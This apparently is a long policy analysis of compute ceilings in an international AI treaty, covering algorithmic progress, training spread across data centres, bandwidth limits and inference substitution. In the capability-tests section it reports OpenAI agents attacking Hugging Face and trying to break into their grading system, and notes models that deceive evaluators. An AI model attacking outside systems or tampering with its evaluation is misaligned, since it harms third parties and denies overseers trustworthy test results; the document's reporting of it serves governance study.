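A critic in the post's online discussion called the method unreliable because a few unusual models can change the result a lot. Removing two large models lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44, although the median stayed at 16. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, and many of these models use extra compute when answering. The researcher's overall estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Even the critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of ability.

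The table applies these rates to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The last column uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which one critic of the MIRI draft gave as the size of the largest existing runs.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is worth 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 years |
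| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.5 years |

At the slowest of these rates, a developer could wait three years and then, without exceeding the ceiling, train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began. The rates in the last two rows describe catching up with existing models, which is easier because a developer can train on a stronger model's outputs and already knows that the result is possible. The three-year figures in those rows are not credible forecasts, because developers would have nothing left to copy once they had caught up with the best existing models.

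MIRI's ceiling is far below the largest existing runs, so the faster catch-up rates apply until developers can match today's best models within it. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP was above the training compute of every model that existed when he wrote, so the slower rates are a better guide to how quickly developers could train more capable models within it.

A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer. It also finds that gains depend on the size of the run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for runs of 10^16 FLOP the improvement could have been only 20-fold. This suggests that low ceilings might loosen more slowly than high ones. However, MIRI's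 ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger than those runs, so this is weak evidence that it would hold.

All these estimates use models released before 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If he is right, rates based on older models could be too low.

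### Compute as a measure of danger

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the first full case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

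That paper lists several ways a dangerous model could stay below a threshold. A developer can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. A model can also become more capable by computing for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a threat to training thresholds in general.

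Specific abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps partly reflect how tests score answers. Even so, a treaty's drafters would want to know whether a dangerous ability appears just above or just below their ceiling, and they cannot learn this from the smooth average relationship between compute and performance.

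Proposals differ widely on where stricter rules should begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from four groups. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Some of this spread reflects different attitudes to risk, but it also shows how little anyone knows about how much compute a dangerous model would need.

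In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, with capability tests as a supplement. The filter spares most small developers any scrutiny. If it picks out a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary work and the regulator takes no further action.

That reply does not apply to ceilings, because a harmless model that exceeds a ceiling is forbidden and no later test can clear it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring developers to register large models has few disadvantages, whereas rules that restrict what developers may do with their models need careful analysis of costs and benefits. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well. Supporters of a ban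 on large runs therefore need a further argument, such as MIRI's view that the possible harm is bad enough to justify forbidding many harmless models.

Other measurements would not obviously be better. Scholefield and colleagues report that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data or algorithms. The number of weights in a model is easy to define, but it mostly tracks compute and is harder to monitor. Heim and Koessler are more hopeful about "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. Governments would have to agree on that adjustment before a treaty could use the measure, and current estimates of yearly improvement range from none to 50-fold.

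### Limits on tested capabilities

A treaty could avoid the proxy problem by limiting abilities directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, takes this approach in a plan with three steps:

- AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including access to training systems as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
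- The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Amodei's plan includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. A small model could therefore trigger a checkpoint, and the checkpoints would not limit the size of a harmless one.

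Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay proposes legislation that would also include audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. One company's decision to invite evaluators is useful evidence that the arrangement is practical, but it doesn't show that a rival government would accept evaluators.

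The main objection to capability limits is that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it might be impossible to contain. This objection led MIRI to propose limiting compute instead.

Amodei's plan partly answers this, since embedded evaluators could test a model several times during training. The MIRI draft allows similar tests on monitored runs. But repeated testing works only if the evaluators recognise a dangerous ability early and can stop the run before someone steals or misuses the model. They would have little warning of an ability that appeared abruptly between two tests.

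The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not treat its evaluations as proof of safety. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps people without expertise. Such trials would be slow and expensive to run at every checkpoint.

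This problem is greater because a capability test, unlike a chip count, might depend on the cooperation of the system being tested. In one of the incidents that persuaded Amodei to write his essay, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading their performance. Chinese safety guidance also lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk.

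For an international agreement, access may be the hardest part. An inspector can count chips without seeing a company's code, but an embedded evaluator would see some of its most valuable secrets. Zhao says China's current rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside laboratories. He also points out that Amodei combines his safety proposals with efforts to preserve America's lead, including restrictions on chip sales to China. Beijing would probably consider this when judging an offer of evaluators.

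Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, criticises the plan from the opposite direction in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If no known safeguard is good enough for a very capable model, a checkpoint would have to become an indefinite ban. Evaluators would then need to stop development before the model reached the abilities they were testing for, so they would again face MIRI's problem of setting a limit in advance.

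### What it costs to keep a ceiling effective

Defenders of compute ceilings usually reply that governments can lower them as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to give the same protection. A run at the ceiling would then cost about $37,000 instead of about $1 million. At MIRI's assumed speed, a secret cluster of 16 H100s could exceed the ceiling in 27 days instead of two years. At the sixfold rate, the ceiling would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP over the same three years, below the level at which the draft now begins to monitor runs.

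Lowering the ceiling also would not affect models that developers had trained legally before the change. Governments would therefore need to lower it before a new method became widespread, when they would have the least evidence that the method was dangerous.

Lower monitoring thresholds would give inspectors more work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, even if the thresholds do not change. A treaty with low ceilings would prevent most of those runs, but inspectors would then have to watch far more small ones.

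Regular reviews would limit how far a ceiling could loosen. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which governments would meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators may need to reconsider it as often as every couple of months. Between annual reviews, the ceiling would loosen threefold at the slowest rate in the table and 60-fold at the fastest. If reviews took place every two months, it would loosen between them by only 20 per cent at the slowest rate and about twofold at the fastest.

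Frequent meetings help only if governments agree to act. A country that benefited from the existing ceiling could dispute the estimate of algorithmic progress, and the published ranges are wide enough to make almost any position defensible. A treaty could reduce this problem by lowering the ceiling automatically, perhaps to a third of its previous level each year, unless all parties agreed to keep it where it was. The stricter limit would then take effect if the parties deadlocked. But if algorithmic progress turned out slower than expected, the treaty would forbid more and more harmless training runs.

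MIRI's restrictions on research would address the cause of the problem, but they would require monitoring scientists and might miss part of that cause. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. MIRI says its draft would limit improvements in data "to some extent", but a list of approved algorithms would not stop a developer from collecting better examples.

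### Which objections more layers can meet

Some of the sceptics' examples, including fine-tuning, are arguments against using a run ceiling alone. If fine-tuning takes 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 50 times MIRI's separate post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. That ceiling would leave more room for smaller models, since 1 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run is exactly 10^23 FLOP. A stock ceiling could limit other substitutions, such as running many small training projects or letting models compute for longer.

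Better algorithms are a more general problem because they weaken all three limits at once. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 100,000 permitted chips could do work that once required 2.7 million. Combining the stock ceiling with limits on clusters and training runs would not offset that gain. A stock ceiling might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test new methods, but it would still leave them a large supply unless governments set it well below present holdings.

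No combination of compute limits would stop someone from building a dangerous model that needs very little compute. Such a model could stay below every ceiling and reporting threshold, so governments would learn about it only through capability tests, intelligence work or reports from people who knew of it.

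## Can one training run be spread over many clusters?

A cluster ceiling limits large training runs only if separate clusters cannot pool their work on one model. If they can, a country with 100 clusters of 1,000 chips can train almost anything that a single cluster of 100,000 could, and the cluster ceiling adds little to a limit on the chip stock. Developers already train models across several sites, but the models they have trained so far over ordinary internet connections are far smaller than today's largest.

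### Why training normally needs fast links

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the current batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next batch until the slowest one has shared its results.

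Each update is very large because it contains a number for every weight. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that for a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-R1, each group would have to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes roughly every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips that only answers users' questions with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, because it exchanges only text.

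An ordinary internet connection cannot carry that much training traffic. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), one update for a model of this size would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 updates needed to train DeepSeek's V3 model would take about 5,000 years.

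### Companies can buy faster links

Distance alone is a much smaller obstacle than bandwidth. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Microsoft plans to link AI data centres in different regions for such training. The main reason to spread training out is that few places can supply one site with five gigawatts of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that spreading the demand over several counties or states makes it easier to meet.

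In October 2025, Epoch AI modelled a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring would carry six petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The sites would synchronise after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each synchronisation would take about 0.22 seconds and each batch about five seconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

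Nobody has built anything close to this, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can find enough power. But the estimate suggests that a cluster ceiling would do little to limit training runs if it counted only the chips at one address. A company could keep each site within the ceiling and recover nearly all the lost performance for a small part of its construction budget.

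### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Sites without such links can synchronise less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind, each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps on different data. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

**combined change = sum of the changes at all sites ÷ number of sites**

The clusters apply this change to the shared model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start the next round. If they synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls 500-fold. In Epoch AI's extreme example, that would cut the time from 5,000 years to ten.

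Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that eight workers using this method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments while training continues, which avoids the delay caused by a burst of traffic at each synchronisation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that also avoids waiting for slow or broken sites. A central program merges the updates from whichever sites have sent them, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data.

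Google tested this version on a model with 12 billion weights in four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same kind of network. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of tests, against 64.4 per cent for conventionally trained ones.

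Google has commercial reasons to develop the method. In very large clusters some chip is always failing, and in conventional training one failure can stop all the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single tightly linked system did useful work 40 per cent of the time, while 16 loosely linked groups did so 86 per cent of the time. The method can also combine old and new chips in one run. Treaty drafters should therefore expect low-communication training to keep improving even if no one wants to get around a cluster ceiling.

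The method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because the copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves at different sizes, Epoch AI calculates that eight sites need 1.5 times as many operations as one site for the same result, which is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. This is less favourable than the original finding that eight workers lost nothing, but it is compatible with the tiny gap in Google's test scores, since scores rise slowly with compute.

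### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 governance paper, distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centres from communities that train over the internet, and treats both as a problem for rules that rely on large, visible sites. The communities publish more about their runs than the companies do. The table estimates training operations using the usual rule, which is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

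| Model | Year | Weights | Training data (tokens) | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 in all |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 single chips in five data centres |

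Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, is the most important of these. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call it the largest run of its kind by both compute and model size, though Epoch AI's estimates for earlier runs reach 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the claim about compute depends on the method of counting. Each participant supplied at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82 per cent.

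The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did slightly worse on some other tests, but Meta had used almost twice as much training data. The result is good evidence that the method works, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, it is only weak evidence that the method can produce a leading model. The run used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest existing runs, if those used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have been legal under the MIRI draft, at about half the run ceiling, but would have needed approval.

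DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which is one reason to count memory as well as speed when defining a cluster, as the MIRI draft does. In the Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B runs, each participant held only a few of the model's layers. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B used consumer graphics cards, and *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, reports that the run was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. Cruz claims in *Orion-100B* that a much larger model trained at about 65 per cent of normal speed, but his company stopped the run after two days because of the cost. The run shows that the system can operate at that size, but not that it can produce a good model.

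### Are there enough chips to go round?

Training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall have grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers will struggle to gather enough chips. Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of Epoch AI's range for earlier internet runs, so it is not evidence that the 20-fold growth has continued.

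Two older networks suggest how much computing power volunteers might supply. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on donated computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI site capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. It thinks developers can deal with low bandwidth by combining existing methods, many of which they have not yet tried together or at scale.

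This forecast is reassuring about volunteers but much less so about governments and large companies. They already own the chips, so they would not face the obstacle that Epoch AI expects to hold back internet training. A cluster ceiling would only require them to keep those chips in separate groups.

### How much does a cluster ceiling add?

Epoch AI extends the loss from eight sites to larger numbers by assuming that every eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by 1.5:

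**compute needed, relative to one cluster = 1.5^(log8 of the number of sites)**

This gives a factor of about 2.5 for 100 sites and 6 for 10,000 sites. The table applies it to a country with 100,000 H100s at the standard rate.

| Arrangement | Equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run | Equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 1,000, working alone | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 clusters of 1,000, working together | 7 days | 71 days |
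| One cluster of 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The ceiling makes training a hundred times slower if clusters may not work together, but only two and a half times slower if they may. Almost all of its value therefore depends on forbidding joint work.

The factor of 2.5 is uncertain because Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 participants at once, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 200 times larger than its run. Losses could be worse at that size, or better methods could reduce them. But losses would have to be dozens of times worse for a ceiling that ignored joint training across clusters to be nearly as strict as one that prohibited it.

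### Rules that follow the work

The MIRI draft's bandwidth condition, set at 25 gigabits per second, would cover the fibre ring that Epoch AI modelled but not Google's four-region test, which ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Only the draft's condition on joint work would cover such low-communication training, because it applies at any connection speed. America's November 2026 export rule has a similar condition on joint work.

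A treaty would still have to define joint work. The clearest test is whether the sites contribute to the same set of weights. Two data centres that exchange weight updates once a day would count as working jointly, while two that use copies of one model to answer questions from unrelated customers would count as separate. The test would also need to cover sites that send something other than weight updates. In reinforcement learning, many chips only generate attempts at a task and send the results to a central site as text. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, using more than 800 such contributors, which together used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the weights.

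Adding up the operations used to train each model avoids the problem of defining a cluster. A run of 10^25 FLOP has the same total in one building or in a hundred, so the developer gains nothing by spreading it out. Training across many sites is also less efficient, so 100 sites that together used 10^25 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained at a single site with 4 × 10^24. But the treaty has to apply the ceiling to the total. If each site reported only its own share, each would declare 10^23 FLOP, and none would reach a reporting threshold of 10^24.

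Someone also has to total the computation done across all the clusters. Covenant-72B's participants could join and leave freely, but a central validator scored their work and chose which updates to use, so its operator could have kept that total. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted 17. A treaty would need to specify whether the rejected work counts. Counting it would be simpler, because inspectors could add up all the chips' computation without checking which results the developer kept.

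Neither rule is easy to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for large buildings. A chip registry is therefore useful even for a treaty that limits only clusters or runs.

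### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors could also restrict the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could run a large model for users, because questions and answers are short, but it could not efficiently exchange training updates with other groups. An owner could then keep many thousands of chips in one building and offer some assurance that they were not training a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see the owner's code.

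Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this in 2026 on two machines with two older Nvidia A100 chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation, the most demanding customer use, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. In this small test, a limit of one megabyte a second allowed all the inference but kept ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time.

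Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo with 500 steps between synchronisations, which cut traffic over the whole run from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit withstands this and other basic attempts to defeat it, but acknowledge that it has several major disadvantages and that their prototype was unrealistic in various ways.

The limit would make loading a model slow. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, and sending them at one megabyte a second would take more than 15 days. Operators would need an exception for loading, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used it for training. The monitoring software also ran on the operator's own machines. A rival government would need proof that the software covered every link and that nobody had altered the readings, or would have to install hardware that enforced the limit.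 Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a separate 2026 prototype of such hardware.

The prototype does not show how well the limit would work against the stronger compression that developers now use. Covenant-72B allows a rough check. Its participants could download at up to 500 megabits a second, about 60 times the proposed limit of one megabyte a second. Under that limit, their 70-second exchanges would have taken over an hour, and the run would have gone at less than a quarter of its actual speed. That is a serious slowdown, but a patient developer could accept it, and further compression would reduce it. Negotiators would therefore have to lower the limit as compression improved, but image generation already uses most of the bandwidth it allows.

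## Can inference and synthetic data replace capped training?

Adding up the operations at every site stops a developer from hiding a large run by splitting it across sites, but a developer can still keep the run small and do more of the computing before or after it. A finished model usually performs better with more computing per answer, and a strong model can write training data for a new one. Extra inference is only a partial substitute for training, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. Synthetic data is the harder problem, because its effect on a limit on training runs depends on which operations the treaty counts.

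### Buying ability with more inference

A developer can have a model reason at length before it answers, make many attempts and keep the best one, or divide a task among many agents (copies of the model that plan and act with little supervision). Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyse. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

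A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and will almost certainly do so in 1,000. But those 1,000 attempts also produce about 990 wrong answers, and the right ones have to be picked out. A machine can do this automatically for computer programs and formal proofs, but checking business plans takes much more effort. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts won't help.

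Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how far inference could replace training in models of GPT-4's generation. They tested agents of different sizes on the board game Hex and analysed results for language, vision and coding models.

| Type of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10-fold |
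| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100-fold |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold |

The estimate for language tasks excludes those that need specific facts, because extra inference can't supply a fact the model never learned. In Hex, extra inference could no longer replace training as the agents approached perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected combined techniques to save less than the sum of what each saves alone, because many of them work in the same way.

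### Measurements since reasoning models appeared

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length, in late 2024. Since then there has been enough public test data to check the 2023 estimates. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models by training compute and by the number of tokens they produced during a test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

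A tenfold saving in training therefore required about 14 times as many tokens. (The post gives a factor of about 25, which does not match its token counts.) Smaller models generally use fewer operations per token, so the number of operations probably rose by a smaller factor. This trade-off is close to the better end of the 2023 estimate for ordinary language tasks.

In the same data, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every half-year period, although on some tests newer models could use more tokens before reaching that point. With the same number of tokens, models trained with more compute scored higher.

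Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI used an estimated 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120b. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per training run falls between the two. The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token.

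This comparison suggests that inference replaces training less well on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. If the larger model gains more from extra tokens on hard problems, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them. That is reassuring for supporters of a run ceiling, who worry mainly about hard problems. However, the analysis covers few models, relies on outside estimates of training compute and omits repeated sampling, which offered the largest savings in training compute in the 2023 estimates when answers were easy to check.

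Inference that is too expensive today may become affordable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens; in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year, though it warns that tests may overstate small models' abilities. At the faster rate, an amplified answer that cost $50,000 when a treaty took effect would cost $500 two years later.

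### Does inference defeat a run ceiling?

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known argument that inference might replace capped training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. A model legal under the MIRI draft would then match one trained at Aguirre's ceiling, which is a thousand times higher.

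The numbers are plausible if the gains continue. Ord cites evidence that a tenfold increase in inference is worth a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Four tenfold increases in inference would then be worth an 81-fold to 10,000-fold increase in pre-training, and Ord's thousandfold gain is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. But he says that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smaller o1-mini. That shows companies are finding ways to use more inference, but because it compares two different models, it does not show that one model keeps improving over the whole range.

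A few such answers need little compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights normally answers in 1,000 tokens. At two operations per weight per token, that takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much compute would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about five minutes at the standard rate. Inference usually runs more slowly, but even an hour per answer would be manageable.

A million such answers would take ten years on the same 16 chips, or about 14 hours on 100,000 H100s. A stock ceiling would therefore limit a company that wanted to sell amplified answers to the public, but not a group that needed only a few hundred, for example to design a weapon. Ord raises the same concern about someone who steals a model to use for only a handful of tasks.

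Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that use large amounts of compute. He is more cautious here than in the first version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that part of the recent growth in inference comes from models taking on larger tasks. A model that uses 100 times more compute to write a whole program than to write one function is not necessarily making up for a lack of training.

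Negotiators could account for inference when they choose a ceiling for training runs. If they wanted to prevent the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model and thought inference could make up for 100 times less training compute, they would have to set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. But this factor ranges from about ten for ordinary language tasks to 1,000 or more for programming, so a ceiling strict enough for programming would be far too strict for ordinary language tasks.

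Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP alongside a main threshold of 10^26, for models trained to use a lot of inference. Inspectors would then have to decide which models fit that description. He also suggests testing models with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference into account when they assess risk.

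### Why limits on inference are hard to write and check

A treaty could limit inference directly, as the speed ceilings on running systems would. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the main legal thresholds in Europe and the United States depend on training compute and impose no duties on inference. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains why an equivalent threshold for inference would be hard to define. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference than with training, and several organisations may run parts of the same agent without knowing about one another. An agent may also look up information that someone else used a lot of compute to produce.

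Checking such a limit would be harder still. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that 15 have some basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a state that operates the models itself, and a treaty between governments has to cover that case. Scher and colleagues also expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training.

A stock ceiling avoids these problems because it limits inference without having to define it, but more efficient models would weaken it too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* for November 2026 reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference suggests that a fixed number of chips can do more agent work each year.

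### Turning inference into training

Developers can train on the answers that a model produces with extra inference compute, as well as use them directly. Ord describes how a reasoning model could write large numbers of proofs and programs, which a computer would test. The developer would then add the best ones to the next model's training data. He thinks this could also work for essays if the model edited and graded many drafts, although nobody can check an essay as reliably as a proof.

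In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student learns to give similar answers directly, using much less inference compute than the teacher. Reinforcement learning also uses inference to train models, and much of its compute can go into generating attempts at tasks, as in the INTELLECT-2 run.

A developer can repeat the process by amplifying a model with extra inference, training a new model to match the amplified one, and then amplifying the new model. Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using thousands of evaluations to search ahead before each move. It then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen.

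After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds, it was far stronger than any human player. Even without searching ahead, the final network played at a professional level.

It is unclear whether this would work for language models. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so every game gives a reliable signal. Ord warns that the gains might level off quickly or depend on ever larger models, and as of October 2025 he had not seen any laboratory use the method successfully on a language model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place because models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and inference is getting cheaper. He estimates a median 73-fold yearly fall in the cost of running one group of tests, but other ways of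 averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

Reinforcement learning may also take a lot of compute to improve a model's abilities. Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He also notes that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP of post-training on Grok 4 without an obvious leap in performance. Epoch AI replies that his estimate relies on a few points from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on one axis, and that better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then.

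### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

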